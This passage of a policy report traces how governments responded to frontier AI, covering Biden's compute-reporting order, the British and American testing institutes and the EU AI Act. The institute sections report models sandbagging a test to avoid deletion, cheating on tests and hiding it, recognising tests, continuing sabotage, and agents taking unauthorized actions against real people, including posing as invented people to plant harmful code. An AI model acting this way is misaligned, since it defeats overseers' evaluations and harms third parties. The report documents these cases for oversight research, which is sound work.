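Under the proposal, a company would notify the bureau each quarter if it planned to pass the threshold within six months. The bureau would then send questions about training, security and test results, and the company would have 30 days to answer. A company that no longer had anything to report would still have to confirm this for seven quarters in a row. The draft also addressed the fine-tuning gap by defining training to include fine-tuning.

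The bureau expected the rule to affect zero to 15 companies and take them a total of 5,000 hours a year. Split among 15 companies, that would be about 330 hours each, a small burden for businesses spending $100 million on a training run.

The public could comment until 11 October. Commerce had not issued a final version when the repeal halted the work on 20 January 2025, 101 days after comments closed.

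### No known model crossed the line in time

Epoch AI, a research organization that estimates how much computation goes into training models, found that no model released while the order was in force had used more than 10^26 operations. The first in its data to do so was Grok-3, from Elon Musk's company xAI, according to Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025). xAI released Grok-3 in February 2025, the month after the repeal and more than 15 months after Biden signed the order.

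| Model | Estimated training operations | Share of the threshold |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 2.1 × 10^25 | 21% |
| GPT-4o | 3.8 × 10^25 | 38% |
| Llama 3.1-405B | 3.8 × 10^25 | 38% |
| Gemini 1.0 Ultra | 5.0 × 10^25 | 50% |
| Grok-3 | 4.6 × 10^26 | 460% |

The estimates vary in quality. Epoch AI calculated the figures for Llama and Grok-3 from fairly detailed information, but inferred GPT-4o's from its benchmark scores, a method that is off by a factor of about two on average. GPT-4o's figure would fall short of the threshold even if it were doubled, while Gemini's would reach it if doubled. Epoch AI gives no figure for some models from late 2024, including OpenAI's o1 and Google's video generator Veo 2. One of these models may therefore have crossed the threshold, though the data don't suggest it.

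Release dates also understate what the order covered, because developers had to report their plans as well as their finished models. xAI had presumably begun training Grok-3 before the repeal, so it would have had something to report. The Defense Production Act keeps such reports confidential, so outsiders cannot tell what the government learned. The biological threshold was low enough to apply sooner, and by February 2024 one model already appeared to meet it, according to *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024).

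For the largest general-purpose models, the government was early, reversing the usual pacing problem. As a result, the order's main threshold had only just begun to apply to released models when the order was repealed. Epoch AI projected about 30 notable models above 10^26 operations by the start of 2027 and more than 200 by 2030, when the threshold would no longer have singled out the frontier. To allow for such changes, the order directed Commerce to update the technical conditions regularly.

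### What the repeal ended and what it left

Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 on 20 January 2025, the first day of his second term, through Executive Order 14148, which rescinded a list of Biden's orders. Three days later he signed another order (Federal Register, 2025) directing officials to review everything agencies had done under Executive Order 14110.

IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, reported that the companies' duty to submit safety test results ended immediately. Most of the reports and recommendations already existed, and a software industry representative told the association that they would probably stay in place unless agencies replaced them. The repeal did not cancel the voluntary commitments of July 2023, which had never depended on the order. The US AI Safety Institute also continued under a new name.

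The number 10^26 had meanwhile appeared in other legislation and regulation. California's legislature used it in a 2024 bill, which the governor vetoed. In its last days, the Biden administration used it in an export rule that restricted foreign transfers of the weights of large closed models, as Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits* explains. The Trump administration moved to rescind that rule in May 2025.

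*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) credits the order with showing that governments can run a reporting system based on computation. That seems fair for the survey, but the quarterly system never operated, and nobody tested whether the government could detect false reports. Some of the order's tasks reappeared in Trump's Executive Order 14409 of June 2026, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), but with a voluntary review instead of compulsory reports.

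### Speed and permanence

Supporters of executive orders can point to this one's breadth and speed. It covered weapons, cybersecurity, privacy, civil rights and jobs in a single document. *Biden shocks Big Tech with an executive order* (Jones, 2023) quoted an expert in its headline who said, when the order appeared, that it was "really the first time where the government is ahead of things". The Garante acted sooner, but only on data protection. The fairest comparison with the European Union measures the time until developers first had to comply with a requirement. That took 422 days in the United States and 976 in the EU, whose law imposes much heavier requirements.

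The opposing view is that the next president can undo what a president does alone. Leicht (2024), in *The End Of The Beginning For AI Policy*, warned 48 days before the repeal that the order was in danger. Leicht argues that rules for future dangers impose burdens immediately, while their benefits come later and are hard to see, so they attract opponents before anyone has benefited. On this account, governments would have done better to spend the first years building expert institutions. Leicht concedes that the argument is weaker if severe dangers arrive suddenly, without smaller incidents as warning.

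The repeal showed that Leicht was right about the order's fragility, but waiting may not have produced anything stronger. Congress had held hearings but was not close to passing a frontier AI law, so the alternative to a temporary duty in 2023 was probably no duty. The duty also placed little burden on the few companies it affected, though investors such as Horowitz still campaigned against the threshold.

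Delay within the executive branch is part of why the policy did not last. Agencies normally have to repeat the notice-and-comment procedure to withdraw a final rule, so a finished reporting rule would have been harder to remove than an executive order. Commerce published its proposal only 55 days before the November 2024 election. If it had done so in the spring, it might have finished the rule while Biden was still in office.

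## Government institutes that test AI models

Executive Order 14110 required developers to report the results of their own tests. In the week Biden signed it, Britain and the United States announced institutes that would test models directly. Their researchers measure what a model can do, such as break into a computer network or help somebody make a biological weapon, and how easily users can get around its safeguards. The institutes do not write or enforce rules.

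### Britain's taskforce and the Bletchley deadline

The British government announced a Foundation Model Taskforce on 24 April 2023, 145 days after ChatGPT's release, with £100 million in initial funding. In June it appointed the technology investor Ian Hogarth as chair. Hogarth later reported that the responsible department then employed only one full-time researcher with frontier AI experience, so the taskforce had funding well before it had staff. According to progress reports from AISI, the taskforce's successor, 23 new researchers joined between October 2023 and February 2024. The technical team had more than 30 members by May.

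On 7 June 2023 Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, announced that Britain would host a summit on AI safety that autumn. In August the government set the date for 1 and 2 November, at Bletchley Park. This gave the government a deadline, because Sunak needed something to announce as host and could hardly postpone a meeting of foreign ministers and AI executives. A bill can be delayed by a month with few people noticing. On the summit's second day he launched the AI Safety Institute (AISI), which took over the taskforce's staff and work. This was 337 days after ChatGPT's release and 192 days after the taskforce's announcement.

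The summit also influenced the timing of US policy. Vice President Harris announced the US AI Safety Institute in London on 1 November, two days after Biden signed the executive order.

A summit can force a government to decide by a certain day, but the government must still hire researchers and obtain models. AISI reported in February 2024 that it had begun testing models before their release. It published its first results on 20 May 2024, 200 days after its launch and one day before the next AI summit opened in Seoul, but did not name the models. The first report on pre-release testing of a named model appeared on 19 November 2024, 383 days after the institute's launch.

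### The American institute and its agreements

The US institute belonged to NIST, the standards agency that was also writing the red-teaming guidelines under Biden's order. Congress allowed it up to $10 million for 2024, less than a tenth of the British taskforce's starting budget.

The American institute also had no right to see unreleased models. It signed its first agreements, with Anthropic and OpenAI, on 29 August 2024, 302 days after Harris's announcement and 638 days after ChatGPT's release. The agreements gave NIST access to each company's major new models before and after release, according to the Congressional Research Service. The British and American institutes had agreed in April 2024 to test models jointly and share access to them, and they published their first joint reports that autumn.

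Both institutes dropped the word "safety" from their names in 2025. Britain's became the AI Security Institute in February, keeping its initials, and in June the Trump administration, which associated "safety" with overregulation, renamed the American one the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). The Congressional Research Service describes a wider shift in US policy from safety, such as building human values into models, to security, such as protecting AI from cyberattacks.

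CAISI added agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI on 5 May 2026, 614 days after its first two, with Anthropic and OpenAI. It had announced no earlier agreement with xAI, although 15 months before, the company had released Grok-3, which exceeded the threshold in Biden's order. MeriTalk reported that CAISI had also renegotiated the Anthropic and OpenAI agreements to reflect the Trump administration's priorities. AISI announced its own partnership with Microsoft on 5 May.

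NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* describes how the testing works. Developers often supply a version of the model with its safeguards reduced or removed. A model that refuses to write malware may still be capable of writing it, and testers need to know what an attacker could do with the model if the safeguards failed. Experts from other agencies can take part, and some tests can run on classified systems.

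NIST says that by May 2026 CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some on advanced models that had not yet been released. That is about one every 15 days since the first agreements. NIST did not name the models or say how many were tested before release, so outsiders cannot check most of this record. The Congressional Research Service notes that the original agreements did not provide for public transparency about testing.

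### Institutes in other countries

| Institute | Founded or announced | Days since ChatGPT | International AI meeting within two weeks |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Office | 24 January 2024 | 420 | None |
| Japan | 14 February 2024 | 441 | None |
| Singapore | 22 May 2024 | 539 | Seoul summit |
| Canada | 12 November 2024 | 713 | San Francisco meeting of institutes |
| South Korea | 27 November 2024 | 728 | San Francisco meeting of institutes |
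| India | 30 January 2025 | 792 | Paris summit |
| France | 31 January 2025 | 793 | Paris summit |
| Australia | 25 November 2025 | 1,091 | None |

Five of the eight dates fall during an international AI meeting or within 11 days of one. This is probably not a coincidence, and it suggests that the Bletchley pattern continued. Governments found it easier to announce an institute when they expected other governments to ask about their progress.

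The dates mark different kinds of events. Singapore gave the title of AI safety institute to an existing university research center, while Australia announced an institute due to open the following year. AISI reported a partnership with the Canadian institute in May 2024, almost six months before Canada launched the institute. Unlike the institutes, the EU AI Office also enforces a law.

Few of these institutes have a public record of testing individual frontier models before release. Much of their shared work concerns methods. In July 2025, for example, several published a joint exercise on testing AI agents, systems that carry out tasks with little supervision. A year later, their international network met in Seoul to continue work on common practices.

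### From release to published evaluation

| Model | Release | Evaluation published | Institute | Days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (upgraded) | 22 October 2024 | 19 November 2024 | UK and US | 28 |
| OpenAI o1 | 5 December 2024 | 18 December 2024 | UK and US | 13 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 20 January 2025 | 30 September 2025 | US | 253 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 7 April 2026 | 27 April 2026 | UK | 20 |
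| DeepSeek V4 | 24 April 2026 | 7 to 21 July 2026 | UK | 74 to 88 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 3 September 2026 | 28 September 2026 | UK | 25 |

The institutes tested the first two models before release, so the companies and officials could see results before the public could use the models. For these two, the last column measures only the delay in publication. An institute may also publish several evaluations of one model. The Mythos Preview entry refers to a study of whether models would sabotage AI safety research, but AISI had already published a test of Mythos Preview's hacking abilities within 13 days of the announcement.

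The institutes took longest to evaluate DeepSeek's models. They had no agreement with the company, so they had to wait for the public release. After that they needed no permission, because the weights are public. Even so, the evaluation of R1 by the American institute, CAISI, came out 243 days after Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, had blocked DeepSeek's chatbot. The Garante only had to establish how the company handled personal data, whereas CAISI had to measure what the models could do. By then DeepSeek had released newer models, which CAISI's evaluation also covered.

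Late results can still be useful to governments. The July 2026 study that included DeepSeek V4-Pro found that recent open models matched the hacking abilities of closed models released four to seven months earlier, according to AISI. Through most of 2025 the gap had been six to ten months. These figures help officials estimate how soon an ability will spread beyond the companies that can restrict it. AISI's evaluation of GPT-6 Astra had more immediate implications, because it found that in simulations the model attacked the software supply chain without authorization more often than earlier OpenAI models did. By then, the model had been on the market for almost four weeks.

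### Access depends on consent

Anthropic launched Claude Mythos 5.1 for approved partners on 1 September 2026. Kelly (2026, *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*) reports, citing the Financial Times, that the company did not let the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) test the model beforehand, although it gave access to similar American organizations. This was the first time Anthropic had bypassed AISI before a release, according to Jones (2026, *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute*).

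Anthropic said that only a group of US organizations could use the model for now, and that it was working with the US government to widen access. That does not fully explain the decision. *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* (Ticong, 2026) points out that the previous model, Mythos 5, was also restricted to selected US organizations, yet AISI was allowed to test it. The British government did not complain publicly. The Cabinet Office said only that AISI continued to work closely with companies, including Anthropic.

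The institute lost a few weeks and the chance to help improve the model's safeguards before launch. Ticong reports that in earlier rounds, Anthropic had given government researchers models at several stages of development, along with early safeguards and internal security information, and had changed its defenses in response to what they found. An institute that first sees a model after launch can still find flaws, but users are already exposed to them. The exclusion was brief, though, since AISI tested a pre-release version of the next model, Mythos 5.2.

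An institute with full access to a model still cannot stop its release. AISI has no statutory powers over companies. In the United States, Trump's executive order of June 2026 encourages companies to give the government early access to their models but expressly rules out mandatory licensing or preclearance, as Davis Wright Tremaine explains. Testers who find something alarming can warn the company, inform other officials or publish their findings. Their advice can influence decisions, as when CAISI took part in clearing GPT-5.6 for release, but any power to enforce it must come from another part of government.

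When testing is voluntary, companies may be more willing to share unfinished models and security details, because they are dealing with a research partner and not a regulator that could use the information in a prosecution. But a company can also withdraw when the results are most likely to be unwelcome. The Congressional Research Service also warns of gaps if major developers decline to take part. Proposals for mandatory testing aim to close such gaps.

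### Staff, computing power and a pause in testing

AISI says it is the world's largest government team working on AI safety and security research, and that it studied more than 30 frontier systems in its first two years. The institutes' workload grows as more companies build models and as each model can do more things. Hiring is difficult because the institutes compete for researchers with the companies whose models they test.

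An institute's computing budget affects its test results as well as how many tests it can run. An AI agent given more computing power can make more attempts at a task and reason for longer. Standard tests cap computing power, and in mid-2026 AISI reported that raising the cap changed both the difficulty of the tasks agents could complete and the apparent speed of AI progress. A test with a low cap may therefore miss an ability that a well-funded attacker would discover. AISI has since released a tool that stops a test once the result is precise enough, which leaves more computing power for uncertain cases.

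Testing dangerous abilities can itself cause harm. In August 2026 AISI reported that AI agents had taken unauthorized actions against real people and organizations during a hacking test. According to Ticong, the researchers had given the agents internet access and disabled the developers' cyber safeguards. They counted 19 unauthorized actions in 10 of 122 runs, all but two of them involving Mythos 5. One agent tried to slip harmful code into a real open-source project and posed as invented people to win the maintainer's approval. A human rejected the code, and investigators found no real harm.

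The institute paused its highest-risk cyber tests in response. It introduced tighter internet controls and live monitoring, and was ready to resume most of its work by 1 October, according to AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026). Mythos 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, two of the year's most capable models, both came out during the pause, when AISI's capacity for the riskiest tests was at its lowest. It could still run other tests on Astra. Anthropic had also suspended some outside cyber tests after the incident, which may partly explain why it withheld Mythos 5.1.

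### Models that recognize tests

Safety tests assume that a model behaves the same way in a test as in real use. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) concluded that reliable testing before release had become harder because models more often distinguished tests from real use and exploited loopholes in the tests. Dangerous abilities could therefore go unnoticed until after release.

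Some errors make a model look weaker than it is. IAPS's *Evaluation Awareness* describes an experiment in which OpenAI's o3 took a chemistry test containing a hidden note that said high-scoring models would be deleted. The model worked out the correct answers, then deliberately failed the test, a behavior researchers call sandbagging. Cheating makes a model look stronger than it is, because the model may appear to have solved a hard problem when it has only found a flaw in the test. Every model AISI examined for cheating attempted it, and the models did not reliably admit it when asked. An institute therefore cannot correct its results simply by assuming that models are more capable than their scores indicate.

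Within a few months, Chinese models went from almost never recognizing tests to doing so nearly as often as American models, according to *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests* (Chow, 2026). In one test, DeepSeek V4 Pro wrote in its reasoning that the scenario was probably fictional.

A model that suspects it is being tested may behave better than it otherwise would, which matters most in tests of how a model chooses to behave. AISI's April 2026 study of Mythos Preview included a test of whether a model would continue sabotage that was already under way. Mythos Preview actively did so 7% of the time, compared with 3% for Claude Opus 4.6 and never for Opus 4.7. AISI warned readers to interpret the results cautiously, partly because models were increasingly aware of being tested. The zero for Opus 4.7 could mean that it is safer or that it noticed the test more often.

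More realistic tests are the obvious remedy, and they have worked before. In 2025 AISI built coding tests that four leading models could tell apart from ordinary use little better than chance. By December 2026 the outlook was worse. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) report in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* that many of the properties that make AI agents possible to monitor are weakening, some faster than AISI had expected. According to AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), the pre-release version of Mythos 5.2 considered in 96% of cases that it might be in an alignment test, which checks whether a model behaves as its developers intend.

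That figure does not show that the model can tell tests from real use. A model that always suspected a test would have the same reason to behave well in both. The danger is a model whose suspicions are usually right. To find out whether they are, testers must compare the model's behavior in tests with records of real use. Those records belong to the companies, so this check also depends on their consent.

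## The European Union's AI Act

Testers in Britain and the United States need a company's consent to examine an unreleased model. Since 2 August 2026, the AI Act has let the European Commission, the European Union's executive, demand access to general-purpose models and fine companies that refuse. The Commission gained these powers 1,341 days after ChatGPT's release. Negotiating and adopting the law took 610 of those days, and the other 731 were a phase-in period that legislators wrote into it.

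### Why the 2021 proposal missed general-purpose models

The Commission proposed the Act on 21 April 2021, 588 days before ChatGPT's release. Like EU product-safety law, the proposal based its rules on what a product is for. It would ban a few uses of AI and classify others as "high-risk", such as screening job applicants or scoring people's credit. Companies that built systems for high-risk uses would have to manage risks, check their data and assess their own compliance before selling them. Other systems would be subject to few or no requirements.

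A model that can draft a poem, debug code or rank job applicants has no single purpose, so it had no obvious place in this scheme. Verfassungsblog's *The EU's Pacing Problem* (2023) points out that the proposal did not define general-purpose AI. Such AI already existed when the proposal was written, as OpenAI had introduced GPT-3, a forerunner of the model behind ChatGPT, in 2020.

Governments noticed the gap before the public did. The Council, where ministers from the member states sit, adopted its position on 6 December 2022, six days after ChatGPT's release, so the drafting must have preceded the release. The text covered general-purpose systems but left the Commission to decide later which of the high-risk duties they would have to meet.

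ChatGPT's release changed what legislators were willing to write into the law. On 14 June 2023, 196 days after the release, the European Parliament adopted a position that would place separate duties on developers of "foundation models", requiring them to assess and reduce risks, register their models and publish a summary of the copyrighted material used in training. Parliament had been working on the bill for two years but added these duties only in the last few months, which is good evidence that the release caused the change.

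### The dispute over frontier models

The Commission, Parliament and Council then negotiated a common text. In November 2023 France, Germany and Italy opposed binding rules for foundation models. They proposed codes of conduct for developers instead, at first without penalties, and argued that the law should regulate uses of AI rather than the underlying technology. France had a promising developer to protect in Mistral, and Germany had one in Aleph Alpha. According to Verfassungsblog, AI companies were also lobbying to keep foundation models out of the Act, arguing that slowing the technology down was impossible or unwise.

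The negotiators reached a deal on 8 December 2023, 373 days after ChatGPT's release. Parliament kept binding duties, but the heaviest would apply only to the most capable models. The three governments got a code of practice, which companies could use to show they complied.

### Two levels of duty

Every provider of a general-purpose model must document it for the authorities and for businesses that build on it, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content. Under the Commission's guidelines, a model counts as general-purpose if its developer trained it with more than 10^23 operations and it can generate language, according to PubAffairs Bruxelles' *EU rules on general-purpose AI models start to apply tomorrow*.

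Further duties apply to models with "systemic risk", meaning a risk of large-scale harm. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) gives the examples of chemical, biological and nuclear incidents, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and loss of control over AI. Providers must test these models, including by attacking them, reduce the risks they find, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft.

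The law presumes that a model poses systemic risk once its training has used more than 10^25 operations. The provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of crossing that threshold, or of learning that it will. The provider can try to show that its model does not pose such a risk, and the Commission can designate an unusually capable model below the threshold as posing one.

The presumption starts at a tenth of the threshold in President Biden's executive order, so a developer running 25,000 A100 chips at full speed would reach it in about two weeks instead of 21 weeks. Unlike the American threshold, it was low enough to cover an existing model. GPT-4, on the market nine months before the deal, had used about twice the EU threshold's amount of computation. But unless the Commission raises the threshold, it will cover more and more models that are nowhere near the frontier.

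### Drafting time and phase-in

| Stage | Date | Days since ChatGPT | Days since previous stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Council position | 6 December 2022 | 6 | |
| Parliament position | 14 June 2023 | 196 | 190 |
| Political agreement | 8 December 2023 | 373 | 177 |
| Act in force | 1 August 2024 | 610 | 237 |
| First bans apply | 2 February 2025 | 795 | 185 |
| General-purpose duties apply | 2 August 2025 | 976 | 181 |
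| Commission can enforce them | 2 August 2026 | 1,341 | 365 |

Little of substance changed in the 237 days between the political agreement and entry into force. Officials finished the technical wording, lawyers checked it in the EU's official languages, and Parliament and the Council held their final votes. Part of the 610-day drafting lag was therefore spent on procedure after the difficult decisions had been made.

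Once the Act was in force, providers had a year to prepare for the duties on general-purpose AI models. Soares (2026) explains in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* that providers then had to comply for a second year, during which the Commission could not yet investigate or fine them. The European Commission describes that second year as a planned interval. Its AI Office, which supervises these models, received information from providers and discussed with them how to improve their risk assessments. The office still prefers such talks and keeps its formal powers for when they fail.

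During the year without penalties, OpenAI released six flagship models, from GPT-5 to GPT-5.6 Sol. GPT-5 came out five days after the duties began, so it had to comply at once. Models already on the market by 2 August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. Companies retire models so quickly that few of the exempt ones will still be in wide use by then, which limits the exemption's effect.

Would a shorter phase-in have helped more than an earlier start? Kim (2026), in *Dynamics of Socio-Institutional Asynchrony in Generative AI*, tries to answer this with a simulation based on the Act's dates. One S-shaped curve stands for the spread of the technology and another for the coverage of the rules, and the accumulated gap between them is the "social burden". The midpoint of the rules' curve depends on the lag before they start, L, and the length of the rollout, D:

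midpoint = L + D/2

If the rollout starts 1.67 years (610 days) after ChatGPT's release (L) and lasts two years (D), its midpoint comes 2.67 years after the release, almost exactly when the duties for general-purpose AI models began. Starting a year earlier would cut the burden by 64%, compared with 30% for halving the rollout to one year.

This result follows largely from the formula, in which cutting L by a year moves the midpoint by a full year, twice as much as cutting D by a year. Kim acknowledges that the model rests on theoretical assumptions, not historical data, and treats the percentages as illustrations. The Act's history also complicates the advice to start early, because the EU proposed its bill 588 days before ChatGPT's release and included no rules for the kind of model ChatGPT uses.

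### A code of practice finished 23 days before the duties

The Act requires providers, in broad terms, to assess and reduce systemic risks, and the Code of Practice was meant to set out how. Drafting began on 30 September 2024 with a meeting of nearly 1,000 participants from companies, universities, civil society and governments. Independent experts chaired the working groups and published three drafts, in November, December and March, collecting comments on each.

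The Act required the code to be ready by 2 May 2025. The chairs delivered it on 10 July, 69 days late and 23 days before the duties applied. The Commission formally judged it adequate on 1 August, one day before the duties applied. OpenAI released GPT-5 on 7 August, 28 days after the chairs delivered the code.

The code has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. Under the safety and security chapter, a company decides in advance which levels of risk it will accept and reports to the AI Office on each new model. It must also report a serious disruption to critical infrastructure within two days of learning of it, and a serious cybersecurity breach within five days.

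Signing the code of practice is voluntary. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed, xAI accepted only the safety chapter, and Meta refused. A company that does not sign still has to obey the Act and show its compliance another way. The code took 283 days to write, which is quick for a document that nearly 1,000 people could comment on. It was finished late, but this mattered less because penalties were still a year away. This is an argument for phasing in penalties, since the Commission could otherwise have fined companies for breaking duties that nobody had explained until three weeks earlier.

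### The Digital Omnibus and the high-risk delay

The high-risk rules, the core of the 2021 proposal, fell much further behind schedule. Companies were supposed to rely on technical standards that would translate the Act's requirements into engineering terms. The Commission had asked European standards bodies to deliver these standards by the end of April 2025, but the bodies missed the deadline. Many governments had also failed to appoint the authorities that would enforce the rules.

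The European Commission proposed a postponement on 19 November 2025 in its *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2025), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI. An omnibus is a single law that amends several others. Negotiators had hoped for a deal in late April 2026 but disagreed over the overlap with product-safety law, according to Mondaq's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). They reached a deal on 7 May. Parliament approved the text on 16 June and the Council on 29 June, and it entered into force on 27 July, six days before the first high-risk rules would have applied.

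| High-risk systems | Original date | New date | Days since ChatGPT, original | Days since ChatGPT, new |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stand-alone uses, such as hiring and credit scoring | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 | 1,341 | 1,828 |
| Parts of regulated products, such as medical devices and toys | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 | 1,706 | 2,072 |

In the preamble to the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), legislators argued that without standards or national authorities, companies would have paid far more to comply than the original date justified. A firm that guessed at the requirements in 2026 might have had to redo the work when the standards appeared. Companies had also lobbied for the delay.

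Diego Naranjo of the Civil Liberties Union for Europe said that the law weakened the protection of fundamental rights and empowered large technology companies. His colleague Eva Simon objected that it postponed safeguards before they could take effect. Critics also complained that the Commission had skipped the usual impact assessment, according to ComplexDiscovery's *EU rewrites the AI Act’s clock and bans nudification tools* (2026). Support in Parliament fell from 569 votes for its negotiating position in March to 423 for the final text in June, while abstentions rose from 23 to 174, though the two texts differed.

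The supporters were right that the rules were not ready. But standards bodies and governments were responsible for the missing pieces, and the delay harms people whom an AI system rejects for a job or a loan. The postponement also set an awkward precedent, since authorities that prepare late have now seen the deadline move. According to Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, the Commission had first proposed tying the new dates to the readiness of standards, with December 2027 as the latest date for stand-alone uses. Legislators instead chose fixed dates, which are more predictable but will take effect even if the standards are not ready.

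The Omnibus left the duties for general-purpose models, including frontier models, and the Commission's enforcement date unchanged. It also extended the AI Office's supervision to most products that a company builds on its own general-purpose model, so the office can examine a chatbot as well as the model underneath.

### Grok and the first responses

Around the turn of 2026, while the Commission's proposal was waiting for Parliament and Council, users of the social network X began asking Grok, xAI's built-in chatbot, to undress women in photographs that other people had posted. Grok often complied and published the results on X. Some of the images may have been child sexual abuse material, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026).

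The practice spread over several days and has no exact starting date, so the intervals below run from 1 January 2026.

| Date in 2026 | Government | Action | Days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 January | India | Gave X 72 hours to act and report | 1 |
| 10 January | Indonesia | Blocked Grok temporarily | 9 |
| 11 January | Malaysia | Blocked Grok temporarily | 10 |
| 12 January | Britain | Opened an investigation of X | 11 |
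| 14 January | California | Opened an investigation of xAI | 13 |
| 26 January | European Commission | Opened an investigation of X | 25 |
| 26 March | European Parliament | Voted to add a ban to the Omnibus | 84 |
| 7 May | Parliament and Council | Agreed on the ban | 126 |
| 27 July | EU | Omnibus in force | 207 |
| 2 December | EU | Ban applies | 335 |

Everything in the table up to the end of January relied on existing powers. Britain's media regulator, Ofcom, used the Online Safety Act, and the Commission used the Digital Services Act, which requires large platforms to assess and reduce the risks they create. Indonesia and Malaysia acted almost exactly as fast as Italy had against DeepSeek, and like Italy they blocked the service first and negotiated afterwards. In mid-January X said it would stop Grok from editing pictures of real people into revealing clothing. Both countries had restored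 access by early February, after X promised safeguards.

These powers applied to X as a platform, or Grok as a website, but did little about the many small "nudification" apps that exist only to produce such images. The AI Act did not ban those apps, so banning them required a new law.

### Why the nudification ban moved faster

Michael McNamara, an Irish member of the European Parliament who led its work on the Omnibus, says he made sure the law would cover the issue, according to Irish Legal News' *EU ban on AI ‘nudifier’ apps takes effect after McNamara-led push*. The ban became law 207 days after the images began to spread, while the general-purpose rules took 610 days from ChatGPT's release.

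Both sets of rules were added to a bill that the Commission had already proposed, so the availability of a bill does not explain the difference. But the Omnibus was much shorter than the AI Act, and it had a deadline. If Parliament and Council had not finished before 2 August 2026, the high-risk rules would have applied without standards. Anyone who wanted to postpone those rules therefore had a reason to settle the rest of the bill quickly. The Omnibus took 250 days from proposal to entry into force, compared with 1,198 for the AI Act.

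The ban was also simpler to write. The Act already had a list of prohibited practices, with penalties attached, so legislators only had to add two entries and define them. They did not need a threshold, a code of practice or a technical standard. No large government defended nudification apps as France and Germany had defended their model developers. Companies had 128 days to prepare after the law entered into force, about a third of the time general-purpose providers had.

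The ban applies to companies that offer AI systems intended to make sexual images of identifiable people without their consent, or child sexual abuse material. It also applies when such output is foreseeable and reproducible and the company lacks reasonable safeguards, such as training the model to refuse or filtering its output. A general tool like Grok would fall under the ban only in this second case. Users break the law if they use any AI system to make such material. The rule on adults covers only realistic images, and one campaigner objected that requiring an identifiable victim leaves some people unprotected.

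The EU's ban on AI "nudification" apps took effect on 2 December 2026, with fines of up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, according to the European Commission's *EU ban on AI ‘nudification’ apps starts to apply*. The same day, the Commission used the Digital Services Act to ask Apple, Google and Meta how they were keeping these apps off their services.

Researchers found nine of the ten most popular nudification sites still online on the afternoon the ban took effect, according to NewsIreland.EU's *EU bans AI ‘nudification’ but apps still online* (2026). The ten had drawn more than six million visits from the EU in October. "A ban that nobody enforces is like a speed limit without speed cameras", said Lena Schilling, an Austrian member of Parliament. A check on the first day is too early to show that the ban has failed, but she had reason to worry. As of June, only eight of the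 27 member states had named the authorities that would enforce it, and the Commission's guidelines on the ban were still a draft, open for comment until 8 January 2027.

### What the Commission can now do without a new law

Parliament and the Council expected the Act to become outdated, so they let the Commission change parts of it through delegated acts, which take effect unless Parliament or the Council objects, normally within three months. The Commission can use these acts to raise or lower the 10^25 threshold or add to the list of high-risk uses. Even with drafting and consultation, this should take far less time than the 1,198 days the original law took.

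A 2023 Verfassungsblog post recommended broad delegation as a remedy for the pacing problem, and an AI Office that could order urgent interim measures. It also noted that delegation weakens democratic control, since elected members no longer have to approve each change. Their right to object only partly restores that control, because blocking a measure takes more effort than letting it pass.

The Commission can also write procedural rules. On 20 July 2026, 13 days before enforcement began, it adopted *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), which sets out how it will examine models. It can demand as much access as the provider's own employees have, including to the weights and source code, and can make the provider switch off logging so that the company cannot watch the tests.

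Under the same regulation, the Commission can order interim measures in urgent cases before it opens formal proceedings, such as keeping a model off the market. This requires a risk of serious damage and initial evidence that the provider has broken the Act. If both conditions are met, nothing in the text prevents a decision within days. But a company might challenge such an order in court. The Act let the Commission set "detailed arrangements" for its proceedings, and a judge could decide that blocking a product goes beyond that power. The risk is real, since the Court of Rome annulled Italy's fine on OpenAI over a question of competence.

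The Act was slow to arrive, but the Commission no longer has to wait for Parliament and Council to deal with problems that the Act's existing duties cover, such as a developer that hides an incident or skips its risk assessment. It still has to wait for them when the Act does not mention a kind of harm. For example, the Commission could not have banned nudification apps by delegated act, because only Parliament and Council can add to the list of prohibited practices. The Commission also has no general power to approve models before release, so in most cases it will act on a model that people are already using.

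Speed will also depend on staff. Ojanen, Anttila and colleagues (2025) surveyed 29 European AI experts in 2024 for *Governing rapid technological change* and found broad agreement that the law's ability to keep up would depend more on enforcement than on its scope or technical detail. Few respondents came from industry, so this is mainly the view of academics, think tanks and officials. The AI Office's record gives that view some support. A panel of independent scientists who can alert the office to dangerous models was due to start in August 2025. It was still recruiting that September and first met only around the time enforcement began a year later. Lawfare cites a report that found the office's planned staff and budget inadequate and recommended at least 160 people working on general-purpose models by 2030.

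In October 2026, little more than two months after the enforcement powers began, Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported on the Commission's inquiries in the first case. Formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic could open as early as December, according to Stanciuc's *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (2026).

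## Frontier AI laws in California, New York and Illinois

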